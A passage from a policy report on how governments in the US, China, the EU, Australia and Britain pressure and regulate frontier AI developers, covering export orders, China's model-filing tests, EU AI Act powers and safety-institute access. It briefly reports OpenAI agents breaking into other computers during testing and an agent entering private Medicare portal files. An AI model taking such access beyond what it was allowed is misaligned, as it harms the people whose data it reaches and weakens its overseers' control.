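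Before the board reinstated Huang, Trump and Vance pressed the directors to change their minds. Action News Jax's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, an Associated Press story, reports that the White House chose Vance as its emissary because he had once worked in Silicon Valley. Semafor reported that Trump dialled into a board meeting, but he declined to confirm this. *Nvidia's board was no match for Trump or powerful backers*, by Boyle, Green and Trentmann, quotes him as telling CNBC, "The board decided to do what we wanted to do." Nvidia acknowledged "input from senior levels of the United States government". The directors did not consult the company's senior managers.

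No law lets a president choose who runs Nvidia, but the company needs export licences from his administration, and Congress was debating new limits on its sales. Nobody has produced evidence that Trump or Vance threatened the directors with either. The directors may also have changed their minds for other reasons. Some employees and prominent figures in Silicon Valley wanted Huang back, and the share price rose 31% on the day Nvidia announced his return. The administration also assured the directors that Huang posed no security risk, although the FBI was still investigating the woman's alleged ties to China. Only the government could give that assurance with any authority. There is therefore strong evidence that officials influenced the board, but little that they coerced it.

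In 2025, Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign. Tan kept his job after Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Michael Dell and Huang had spoken up for him, according to TechSpot's *Satya Nadella, Jensen Huang, and Michael Dell all urged Trump*. In both cases, the outcome was the one leading technology executives favoured. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that a president has more influence over company boards when the industry agrees with him.

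### When a request becomes unlawful

The Supreme Court most recently distinguished persuasion from coercion in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo, New York's insurance regulator, had urged insurers to reconsider their ties with the National Rifle Association (NRA) after a school shooting in 2018. According to the NRA, she also told executives at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, that she would be lenient about unrelated violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. The justices held unanimously that officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to drop it, but may not threaten legal trouble to punish or suppress its speech. If the NRA's account was true, Vullo had broken that rule.

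To decide whether an official has crossed the line from persuasion to coercion, judges consider the official's tone and regulatory power, whether the company felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned consequences. The White House has plenty of power over AI developers, and its officials hardly need to mention consequences because developers have already seen the government retaliate against Anthropic.

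*Vullo* has two weaknesses as a protection for developers. Its rule concerns speech, and an official who asks a company to delay a model because it can hack into power stations isn't obviously trying to suppress a view. The ruling also did little for the NRA, because an appeals court held in 2025 that Vullo was immune from damages. The court found that the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

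*Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a month after *Vullo*, shows how hard it is for anyone else to sue. Two states and five social media users sued, saying federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that they lacked standing to sue because they had not shown that officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, would probably cause them future harm. Some platforms had begun removing such posts before the officials contacted them.

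An American business that sued over the delay to GPT-5.6 would have had better evidence than the plaintiffs in *Murthy*, because OpenAI had openly attributed the limited launch to a government request. But the delay was short, and a judge considering an injunction would look for a continuing or future injury. OpenAI could have proved its own injury much more easily, though it had the least reason to sue because it was waiting for the same officials to approve a wider release.

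### Why governments defer to companies

Companies also influence governments. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that business holds a privileged position in every market democracy. Companies decide where to invest and how many people to hire. A government can forbid them to do things, but it can't order them to invest, so it has to give them incentives. Because voters blame politicians for a bad economy, officials look after companies' interests without waiting for a threat or a request. Lobbying and campaign money give companies further influence.

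In July 2025, Trump told an audience that he had thought of breaking up Nvidia to create more competition, until he learned that it was "not easy in that business". His aides had explained that rivals could not soon match its chips, according to *How Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang won over Trump* (Mukherjee, 2025). Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for AI chips. On Trump's account, he dropped the idea without Nvidia having to threaten or ask for anything.

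The stock market creates a similar dependence. Nvidia lost about $1 trillion in value in the days after Huang resigned, and by the time he returned, the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, had fallen for seven days in a row. A president who worries about share prices has an interest in who runs such a company. The president's intervention shows how much he needed Nvidia to do well, though it can also look like control over the company.

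Other evidence fits Lindblom less well. The administration stopped sales of the H20 chip to China in April 2025, and Huang had to lobby for months to get the decision reversed. Neither would have happened if officials automatically deferred to business. The New York Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang wins US chip sales reversal, boosts AI dominance* describes how he travelled with Trump, testified to Congress and made his case in the Oval Office days before the policy changed. Officials linked the change to a trade deal with China, so lobbying may not have been the only cause. Huang has since become one of the president's advisers on AI, but his company still depends on the government for licences.

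AI companies have also lobbied over their own regulation. The White House cut the early-access period for new models from 90 days to 30 after industry objections. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), relaying a consultant's account, attributes the cut partly to the former AI adviser David Sacks.

The industry has also spent heavily on elections. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million for candidates who favour light regulation of AI. Brockman and his wife gave another $25 million to MAGA Inc., the main fund supporting Trump. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group that supports AI safeguards. Donations this large get politicians' attention, but it is hard to tell how much they changed policy, because Trump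 already disliked regulation.

Money and access seem to help companies less once voters take an interest. In an NBC exit poll in November, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, according to Lau and colleagues. Within weeks, leaders of both parties were adding chip controls to the defence bill despite Nvidia's objections. David Vogel, another political scientist, made a similar argument against Lindblom in the 1980s, pointing out that American business had lost many fights over environmental and safety laws in the previous two decades, although the economy depended on it as much as ever.

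The government's treatment of Anthropic suggests a further limit to Lindblom's argument, which is about business as a whole. No government can do without business, but it may be able to do without a particular company. The Pentagon could replace Claude with rival models, whereas it had no replacement for Nvidia's chips. A single frontier developer is therefore protected only while its models are clearly better than everyone else's.

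### Telling compliance from agreement

The best sign that a company's promise reflects government power is that the company publicly objected beforehand. By this test, the June executive order is weak evidence of that power, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all called it an important step (Fortune, 2026), though some of the praise may have been politeness towards a powerful customer. The Accord is also weak evidence for Anthropic and OpenAI, since Amodei and Altman had already promised to let outside evaluators in.

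In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for AI models, and fourteen months later it signed the Accord. Perhaps the US government was harder for an American company to refuse. But Meta may simply have found the Accord less burdensome, since its promises fit on one page, while the European code is long, detailed and tied to a binding law.

The two clearest cases are OpenAI's staged release, which Altman openly regretted, and Huang's return five days after Nvidia's chairman had ruled it out. Neither did the company much harm. OpenAI lost less than two weeks of full sales, and Nvidia's shareholders got richer. Officials met more resistance when they asked for larger sacrifices. Anthropic refused to withdraw Fable or lift its last limits on military use, and both times the government had to resort to a formal order.

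## How China controls its developers

As far as outsiders know, no leading Chinese developer has openly refused its government as Anthropic did in 2026. Chinese companies may agree with their government more often, or they may think an open refusal is too dangerous. The most useful evidence comes from cases where a company could have made more money by ignoring the state's wishes. Several such cases have arisen since 2023, over launching chatbots, buying chips, selling a start-up and letting researchers travel.

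### Filing a model

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), began by regulating recommendation algorithms, which choose which video or news story a user sees next. It required companies to list these algorithms in a registry, which Sheehan and Du (2022) count among the earliest experiments in regulating AI.

Generative AI got its own rules on 15 August 2023, when the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect. They require a security assessment and a filing for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". That sounds narrow, but in practice it covers nearly every public chatbot and image generator, according to ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. Filing an algorithm is largely a formality. Filing a large model is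 much harder, and works roughly like this:

1. The developer tests the model, or hires another firm to do it, and writes a report. The company's legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legal compliance sign it.
2. The developer sends the report to the CAC's local office, along with its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
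3. Officials test the model themselves, usually over several rounds.
4. The local office forwards the application to the central CAC for final approval, as Briefly's *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom* describes. The CAC then adds the service to a public list.
5. The developer displays the model's name and filing number in its product.

A company that only builds an app on somebody else's filed model has an easier route, and registers the app with the local office.

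If a model fails a round, the developer can change it and try again. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but did not open it to the general public until 31 August, two weeks after the rules took effect. According to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), the CAC may take down services that launch without filing, particularly those with many users or illegal content. Under the Interim Measures, regulators can also order a company to correct a violation, and suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. Managers can face criminal charges for what a model produces, as the founder of a service called Alien Chat does over pornographic content that its AI generated.

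The CAC had approved only 64 services by December 2023, according to Cui (2025). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reported a total of 748 by the end of 2025, including 446 that completed their filing that year. The regulatory tracker Digital Policy Alert counted 796 by the end of February 2026, and the CAC announced 72 more for March and April, bringing the total to 868. Most of these are not frontier models. The list also shows only successful applications, so outsiders can't work out how often the CAC refuses one.

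### What the tests look for

China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published the testing criteria in February 2024. Its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* lists 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values" and include inciting subversion and harming the image of the state. Nine concern discrimination. Most of the others concern commercial wrongs, such as copyright infringement, and harm to individuals, such as defamation.

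A developer has to write at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks and give the model at least 1,000 of them. At least 90% of the answers must be free of every risk, so a model can give 100 bad answers out of 1,000 and still pass. Two further tests, each with at least 300 questions, check when the model refuses to answer:

- It must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, or 285 out of 300.
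- It may refuse no more than 5% of the questions it should answer, or 15 out of 300. These include questions about China's political system and history.

The second limit stops a developer from taking the safest course, which would be to train a model that won't discuss Chinese politics at all.

The criteria also require developers to reject any source of training data in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or "unhealthy", and to check at least 4,000 items from their data by hand. American federal law gives officials no comparable control over training data.

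A national standard based on these criteria, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect in November 2025 and kept the 90% pass mark. Alibaba and DeepSeek helped draft it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, doubts that officials can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly.

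Even so, a Chinese developer preparing a launch can learn much more about what officials want than OpenAI could while it waited to release GPT-5.6. The Chinese government also has a routine for examining hundreds of services, whereas the US government improvised its response to Fable. China therefore has what Mann calls infrastructural power, as well as the power to command.

### Models the system misses

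The Interim Measures do not apply to companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A developer can therefore train its strongest model and use it for its own research without filing it with regulators. The rules have no compute threshold and, unlike Biden's order, don't require notice of a large training run. Officials can demand details of a service's training data and algorithms during an inspection, but only if the service is offered to the public.

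The tests also barely cover the dangers that most worry American officials. TC260 told developers to pay close attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself, write malware or help make biological weapons, but set no test for any of these. A question about making a weapon might count under the national security heading, but a bank of questions and answers can't show how an AI agent behaves during several hours of network access. If a Chinese company's agents broke into another firm's computers during an internal test, as OpenAI's did in July, the filing rules would not have required anyone to examine the agents beforehand.

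In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments similar to those American companies made in 2023.

### Shares, funds and Party organisations

The state owns small stakes in some large technology companies that give it more say than their size suggests. In 2021 a company owned by three state bodies, including a fund backed by the CAC, bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and got one of its three board seats. A fund linked to the CAC took 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary in January 2023. Officials call such holdings *special management shares*. Unlike the American government's much larger stake in Intel, which came without a board seat, the ByteDance stake lets the state take part in the subsidiary's decisions. But the state has mostly bought these shares in businesses that carry news and video, so they give it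 more influence over what people see than over which models a company trains.

State investors also put money into AI developers directly. Z.ai raised money in March 2025 from investors owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. In January that year, the central government set up a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). That is a lot of money for a start-up but not for the largest companies. ByteDance alone planned to spend about 100 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2026 if Beijing allowed it, according to ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*, citing the South China Morning Post.

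Much of the industry grew with private funding. DeepSeek began with money from High-Flyer, the hedge fund of its founder, Liang Wenfeng. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, got about $800 million from Alibaba in return for roughly a third of its shares.

The Communist Party also operates inside private companies. Its constitution calls for a Party organisation wherever at least three members work, and China's company law requires firms to support that organisation's activities. In a state-owned enterprise, the Party committee discusses and decides major business questions, while in a private company the Party organisation has the weaker task of promoting Party policy and seeing that the business obeys the law. It can also tell officials what is happening inside the company, though outsiders have little evidence of how much it reports.

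An episode at ByteDance suggests that Party organisations matter less than regulators. In April 2018 regulators permanently closed the company's popular joke app, Neihan Duanzi, over vulgar content. A day later the founder, Zhang Yiming, apologised publicly, promised to strengthen Party work in the company and said he would increase the number of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. ByteDance already had a Party organisation, but Zhang made these promises only after regulators closed the app.

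### Keeping researchers in the country

China's exit law lets government departments stop a citizen from leaving if they decide that the trip might harm national security or interests.

In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. By May 2026 some of them, including people at Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed permission to travel abroad at all, according to *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times. Officials chose them for their importance to the country as well as their rank or employer. In September the government told some AI and chip executives that their spouses and children also needed approval to travel abroad, according to *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한* (정, 2026), which is based on a later Bloomberg story.

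The reports of these travel restrictions all rest on anonymous sources. *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (Ghosh, 2026) noted that Reuters could not immediately verify the first report. Nobody outside the government knows how many people are on the list. If the reports are right, the Chinese government can keep DeepSeek's researchers in the country, a power over developers that the US government lacks. If a US president took over Anthropic, its researchers might leave for other countries.

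The Chinese government still can't make AI engineers do good work, and requiring them to get permission to leave the country may drive some of them away. Ambitious engineers now have a reason to move abroad early in their careers, before officials consider them important enough to need that permission.

### Chips that Beijing held back

In December 2025 the US government said it would license sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. ServerNews, citing Reuters, reported that Chinese developers had ordered more than two million, about three times as many as Nvidia had in stock. But Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) found that the Chinese government had not approved any purchases. Chinese officials were considering whether to require buyers to take a set proportion of Chinese chips with each H200.

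Beijing slightly loosened its restrictions on buying Nvidia chips in July 2026 to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" (Feng 2026, *Game-changer?*). Officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers for training models, but wanted them to run finished models mainly on Chinese chips. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. That is less than a tenth of what the companies had ordered. In November, the large stockpile in Hong Kong still lacked import approval.

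This policy has raised the companies' costs. Nvidia had planned to charge about 1.5 million yuan for a module of eight H200s, less than a quarter of what sellers in mainland China were asking for an eight-chip server by October. The difference gives some idea of how much a legal supply would save the companies, although a server includes other components and American controls also contribute to the shortage.

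President Trump's explanation was that the Chinese "want to develop their own" chips, according to Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*. That is a reasonable aim, since Washington had stopped and restarted sales of a weaker Nvidia chip within a few months in 2025, and Chinese developers could not rely on American supplies. But each developer would rather use the best chips now and let its competitors support Huawei, so only the government could make them all accept worse chips.

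The Chinese government has restricted its developers' purchases of Nvidia chips largely without published rules. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D. A company can't easily challenge an instruction that officials never publish. The method resembles American jawboning, in which officials pressure companies informally, except that Chinese officials can also stop the goods at the border. CNA reports that some buyers have got around the restrictions, with small quantities of Nvidia's H200 chips reaching China through intermediaries and indirect routes.

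Chinese officials have more control over which chips a developer uses than over how well those chips work. They encouraged DeepSeek to train on Huawei chips, according to the Financial Times, but the attempt failed and the company went back to Nvidia.

### The Manus order

Manus is an AI agent that browses the internet and writes reports. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan until the summer of 2025, when it became a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta bought the company on 29 December for more than $2 billion and said the deal complied with the law.

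Chinese authorities soon began investigating whether the sale had broken rules on exporting technology. They also barred two of Manus' co-founders from leaving the country, the Financial Times reported. On 27 April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, ordered both companies to undo the deal (Small, 2026, *Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus*).

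Meta complied, and by June it had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus, according to Lee's *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (2026). In August Manus announced that it would be independent again and would delete data that some users had created since the sale. *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, called this a "rare unwinding" of a large international technology deal.

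China took four months to issue the order, and the companies took more than three months to carry it out, much slower than the American letter that shut down Fable in an evening. But China was able to make both a company that had left the country and its American buyer comply. The founders' presence in China must have helped. Meta's sales to Chinese advertisers, about $18 billion in 2024, may have helped too, though there is no public evidence that officials threatened that business.

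A court challenge would have had little chance. The planning commission also runs China's security reviews of foreign investment, and the Foreign Investment Law makes the resulting decisions final. In the United States, by contrast, Ralls could sue for the evidence behind the order to sell its wind farms.

Manus is imperfect evidence about frontier developers, because it built its agent mainly on other companies' models. But if Beijing intervened over an agent, it would be very unlikely to let a foreign company buy DeepSeek. Chinese founders had been moving to Singapore to escape pressure from both Washington and Beijing, and this order makes that route much less attractive.

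### Are Chinese developers arms of the state?

The National Intelligence Law of 2017, often cited as evidence that China controls its developers, requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with national intelligence work. A Chinese developer that received such a request would have no practical way to refuse it. The state has also shown that it can disrupt the business of a company whose leader displeases it. In November 2020, regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant, Alibaba's payments affiliate, two days before trading was due to start. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them in a speech ten days earlier.

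The claim is therefore largely right about what developers could refuse if the state insisted, but it poorly describes how they normally operate. *China’s AI Landscape*, an analysis of the filing records, finds that private companies, not the state, drive development, and that they specialise in different kinds of model instead of following a single plan.

Local governments also compete to attract AI developers. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) reports that the city has more than 200 filed models, 30% of the national total. This competition gives developers a choice of official backers, though a developer that takes money from a city still has a state shareholder. It may also make the filing system more lenient, because local offices handle the applications and local governments want their companies to succeed.

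The central government has also softened its rules. Its April 2023 draft on generative AI required a security assessment before any public launch, but the final version three months later limited this to services that could influence public opinion (Library of Congress, 2023). The draft also required training data and answers to be "true and accurate", which the Carnegie Endowment (2023) thought chatbots might never achieve. The final rules require only effective measures to improve accuracy. Companies had objected to the draft, and other parts of the state may have too. The CAC issued the draft alone, but seven agencies signed the final version, including the planning commission and the industry ministry, which are responsible for economic growth. The State Council, China's cabinet, put a comprehensive AI law on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it off the plan for 2025.

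Open-weight releases by DeepSeek and Alibaba are limited evidence of independence, because the government encourages open-source AI, partly to spread Chinese technology abroad. The releases do let foreigners remove the political limits that officials test for. The American company Perplexity did this to DeepSeek's R1 in February 2025, within weeks of its release, and Beijing could not recall the copies. Alibaba has kept some of its strongest models closed, which suggests that commercial interests also affect what it publishes.

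The CAC does not seem to treat the leading developers as part of the government. In September 2026, Gizmodo reported that the CAC was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot on suspicion of passing their users' requests to Anthropic's Claude.

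## What governments can do to developers based abroad

Most countries have no frontier developer. Their officials can't search a foreign company's head office or keep its researchers in the country, but they can decide whether it may sell to their citizens. The control this gives them depends on how much the company wants those sales.

Italy's data protection authority has acted against two AI developers based abroad. In March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. OpenAI restored the service four weeks later, after explaining its use of data more clearly, giving Europeans a way to object to it, and adding age checks. In January 2025 the authority questioned DeepSeek, which answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered a block, and DeepSeek's app disappeared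 from Italian app stores, but anyone in Italy could still download the model itself.

### Which models the EU's rules cover

The European Union's AI Act applies the same kind of pressure across a market of about 450 million people. Its rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. A foreign provider generally has to appoint a representative in the EU whom officials can contact.

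All providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they trained on, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Act adds stricter duties for models with *systemic risk*, meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips running at 40% of peak speed would get there in about three days:

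10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 250,000 seconds

A provider must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. So a company that plans to sell in Europe may have to report a training run before finishing it, which US federal law no longer requires. The provider can argue that its model is harmless despite its size. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, which could cover those of efficient developers such as DeepSeek, which trained V3 with only about 3 × 10^24 operations.

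Once a model is in this category, its provider must:

- evaluate it, including with red-team tests;
- assess and reduce large-scale risks, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attackers.

Publishing a model's weights under an open licence does not exempt the provider from the EU AI Act, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes. However, a model that a company uses only internally is mostly outside the Act, because the company has not put it on the European market.

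Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral have signed. Meta refused to sign but must still comply with the Act.

### From a request to a recall

The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then its AI Office, which supervises these models, has been able to demand documents and other information. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself. It can then order the provider to comply or to reduce a serious risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU.

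Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the European Commission can evaluate a model before its release. A developer that objects can postpone its European launch, but this would also delay its sales there.

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is more. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with less than €500 million in turnover. For Anthropic, the starting point is its reported and unaudited revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026 and $16.8 billion for the third quarter. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the largest fine the Commission could impose in 2027 would be:

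$16.3 billion + $16.8 billion + $16.8 billion = $49.9 billion

$49.9 billion × 3% = about $1.5 billion

That fine is about 1,500 times the maximum for a single violation in California, but it is only eleven days' revenue. A year-long ban from Europe would cost a company more in lost revenue than the largest fine if it makes more than 3% of its sales there.

The Commission has fined American technology companies under other laws. In July it fined Google a total of €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates competition on large platforms, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). In September Google changed its search results to stop favouring its other services.

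### The first questions

Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent the requests on 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler's firm represents model providers, so he probably knows when the letters arrived.

Mondaq describes two sets of questions. One asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and how companies monitor models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, which included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office. Arab48 instead says the 30-odd replies were about safety and security. Mondaq's account is more detailed, and if it is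 right, the public does not know how many frontier developers had to answer questions about safety.

The letters were headed "Simple request for information". A company can ignore a simple request under some EU laws, but the Act lets the Commission fine a model provider that doesn't supply the information.

When a journalist asked on 11 September about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that providers should "get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) points out in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public in connection with specific incidents. etailment reported that the Commission was also building secure environments in which to test the most advanced models itself, and was in close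 contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them.

In October the Commission was still reviewing the companies' replies, some of which came from China. It had publicly asked questions and threatened a recall, but had not announced a fine or withdrawn a model. The Act gives the Commission a clearer legal basis for a withdrawal than the US Commerce Department had in June, but it is not yet known whether a large developer would obey or go to court. The procedure will probably be slower than the American one, because the Commission has to gather evidence and hear the company before it can impose a fine.

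### Do companies apply European rules everywhere?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term *Brussels effect* for companies' habit of following EU rules worldwide because a single standard is cheaper than several. In 2018, for example, Microsoft extended the main rights in the EU's data protection law to its consumer customers in every country. If AI developers do the same, the Commission's rules will also protect people outside Europe.

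Some of the Act's duties fit this pattern. A developer normally trains one model for the whole world, so customers elsewhere also benefit when it tests that model for the Commission or guards the weights better. Once a company publishes a summary of its training data, people in any country can read it.

Companies can also keep a product out of Europe. Meta launched its social network Threads in the United States in July 2023 but waited until December to open it in the EU. Apple held back its AI features from European iPhones until spring 2025, blaming the Digital Markets Act. Meta's licence for its Llama 3.2 models that handle images excluded people and companies based in the EU. These cases show that large companies will give up European sales for months when they object to a rule or are unsure what it requires. The disputes were mainly about data protection and competition, however, so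 developers may respond differently to the AI Act's safety rules.

The effect on safety is also hard to measure because developers had begun some of this work before the Act required it. Anthropic published its first policy for managing catastrophic risks in September 2023, nearly a year before the Act came into force. The Act makes such work harder to abandon, at least for a company that wants to keep selling in Europe.

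### What Australia could do when it found out

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent collecting Australian health data got into private files on a government portal for statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that OpenAI did not notice until August. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the government in September by writing to a general email address that staff check once a day. The defence minister, Richard Marles, had met Sam Altman a week before the email arrived.

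Mondaq's *Australia Now Has A National AI Plan. Now What?* reports that the Australian government abandoned its proposal for mandatory AI safeguards in December 2025 and chose to rely on existing laws, updated where necessary. It planned an AI Safety Institute with A$30 million in funding, but gave it only an advisory role and no statutory powers, according to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*. Officials could enforce general laws on privacy, consumer protection and workplace safety, but they had no AI law that would make OpenAI report the break-in or let them examine the model.

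Criminal law also offered little help. Head Topics reported that the agent had broken no current law, though the police said only that they were not investigating because nobody had formally reported a crime. Australian hacking offences generally require that a person meant to gain access, and prosecutors would struggle to prove this if the agent had acted against OpenAI's wishes. The government is therefore considering a "failure to prevent" offence. According to ACS's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a company would commit this offence if it failed to take reasonable steps to stop its model from doing harm.

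On 10 November the Australian government announced it would legislate mandatory rules and create a regulator to enforce them. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* quotes ministers saying the rules would cover all frontier companies "that wish to operate in Australia". Companies would have to allow independent evaluations, report incidents rapidly, keep security controls throughout development and publish their safety frameworks. But Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government published no draft law, start date or definition of a frontier company. Until Parliament passes a law, the government can compel little more from these companies than it could in June.

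In the Medicare incident, banning OpenAI's products in Australia would not have kept the agent out of the portal, because the agent ran on a prototype that OpenAI was still training, not on a product that Australians could buy. A future law could threaten OpenAI's Australian sales if the company trains models carelessly abroad, but Australia has only about 28 million people, so a developer could leave that market more easily than Europe's.

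The Australian government has another source of influence because OpenAI is helping to build a huge data centre outside Sydney. A parliamentary committee has since recommended licensing such sites and giving government agencies early access to frontier models trained in the country.

Inspecting laboratories abroad is harder. The committee wants evaluators to have "employee-like access" to developers. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that companies training elsewhere could meet this requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. Companies would then avoid separate inspections by every country where they sell, but Australia would depend on foreign inspectors, and the American institute is small and no longer publishes its assessments of models.

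### Britain's access by agreement

Britain's AI Security Institute sees many leading models before release, although no law entitles it to. In June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of only a handful of organisations to get early access to both Mythos and Fable (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Developers get expert testing in return for access, so both sides have a reason to continue.

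However, the institute can't insist on seeing a model. According to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, British regulators also have no power to test AI systems before release or to stop a release they consider unacceptably risky.

In September Anthropic initially gave its Mythos 5.1 model only to vetted American organisations. The British institute was not among them, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which relays the Financial Times. Some British officials suspected that the US government had asked for this, but they had no confirmation and Anthropic declined to comment. A British government spokesperson said in AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* that OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release that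 month.

Reports later in September said the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied against the policy, and on 12 October he announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg story on NDTV Profit, describes this as a reversal by Washington. Narayan warned that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

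A committee of MPs wants to replace this voluntary cooperation with law. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that a new regulator could require independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training and prohibit a model's deployment. At the end of November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, was still asking companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's help with evaluations, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, but the announcement included no power to require transparency or evaluations.

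### When the home government says no

Such a law would help Britain against a company that wanted to sell there but refused to be tested. It would have done little about Mythos 5.1, because Britain cannot threaten to ban a model that the developer isn't offering to British customers. If the US government had forbidden Anthropic to share the model, the company would have had to break American law to satisfy a British regulator, and it would almost certainly have obeyed the US government.

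The EU's much stronger law would not have solved this problem either, because the Commission can order a company to take a model off the European market but cannot make it keep one there. When the June export order led Anthropic to shut down Fable everywhere, the Commission could only protest that security was a shared concern and that the measures should not discriminate against partners.

A country can reduce this dependence by developing its own models or running open ones on its own computers. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities* warns that Britain could otherwise lose access "at the whim of its partners". The British government is investing £1.6 billion in domestic AI companies and hardware, less than Anthropic's current revenue over two weeks.

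## Testing a treaty's obligations against existing powers

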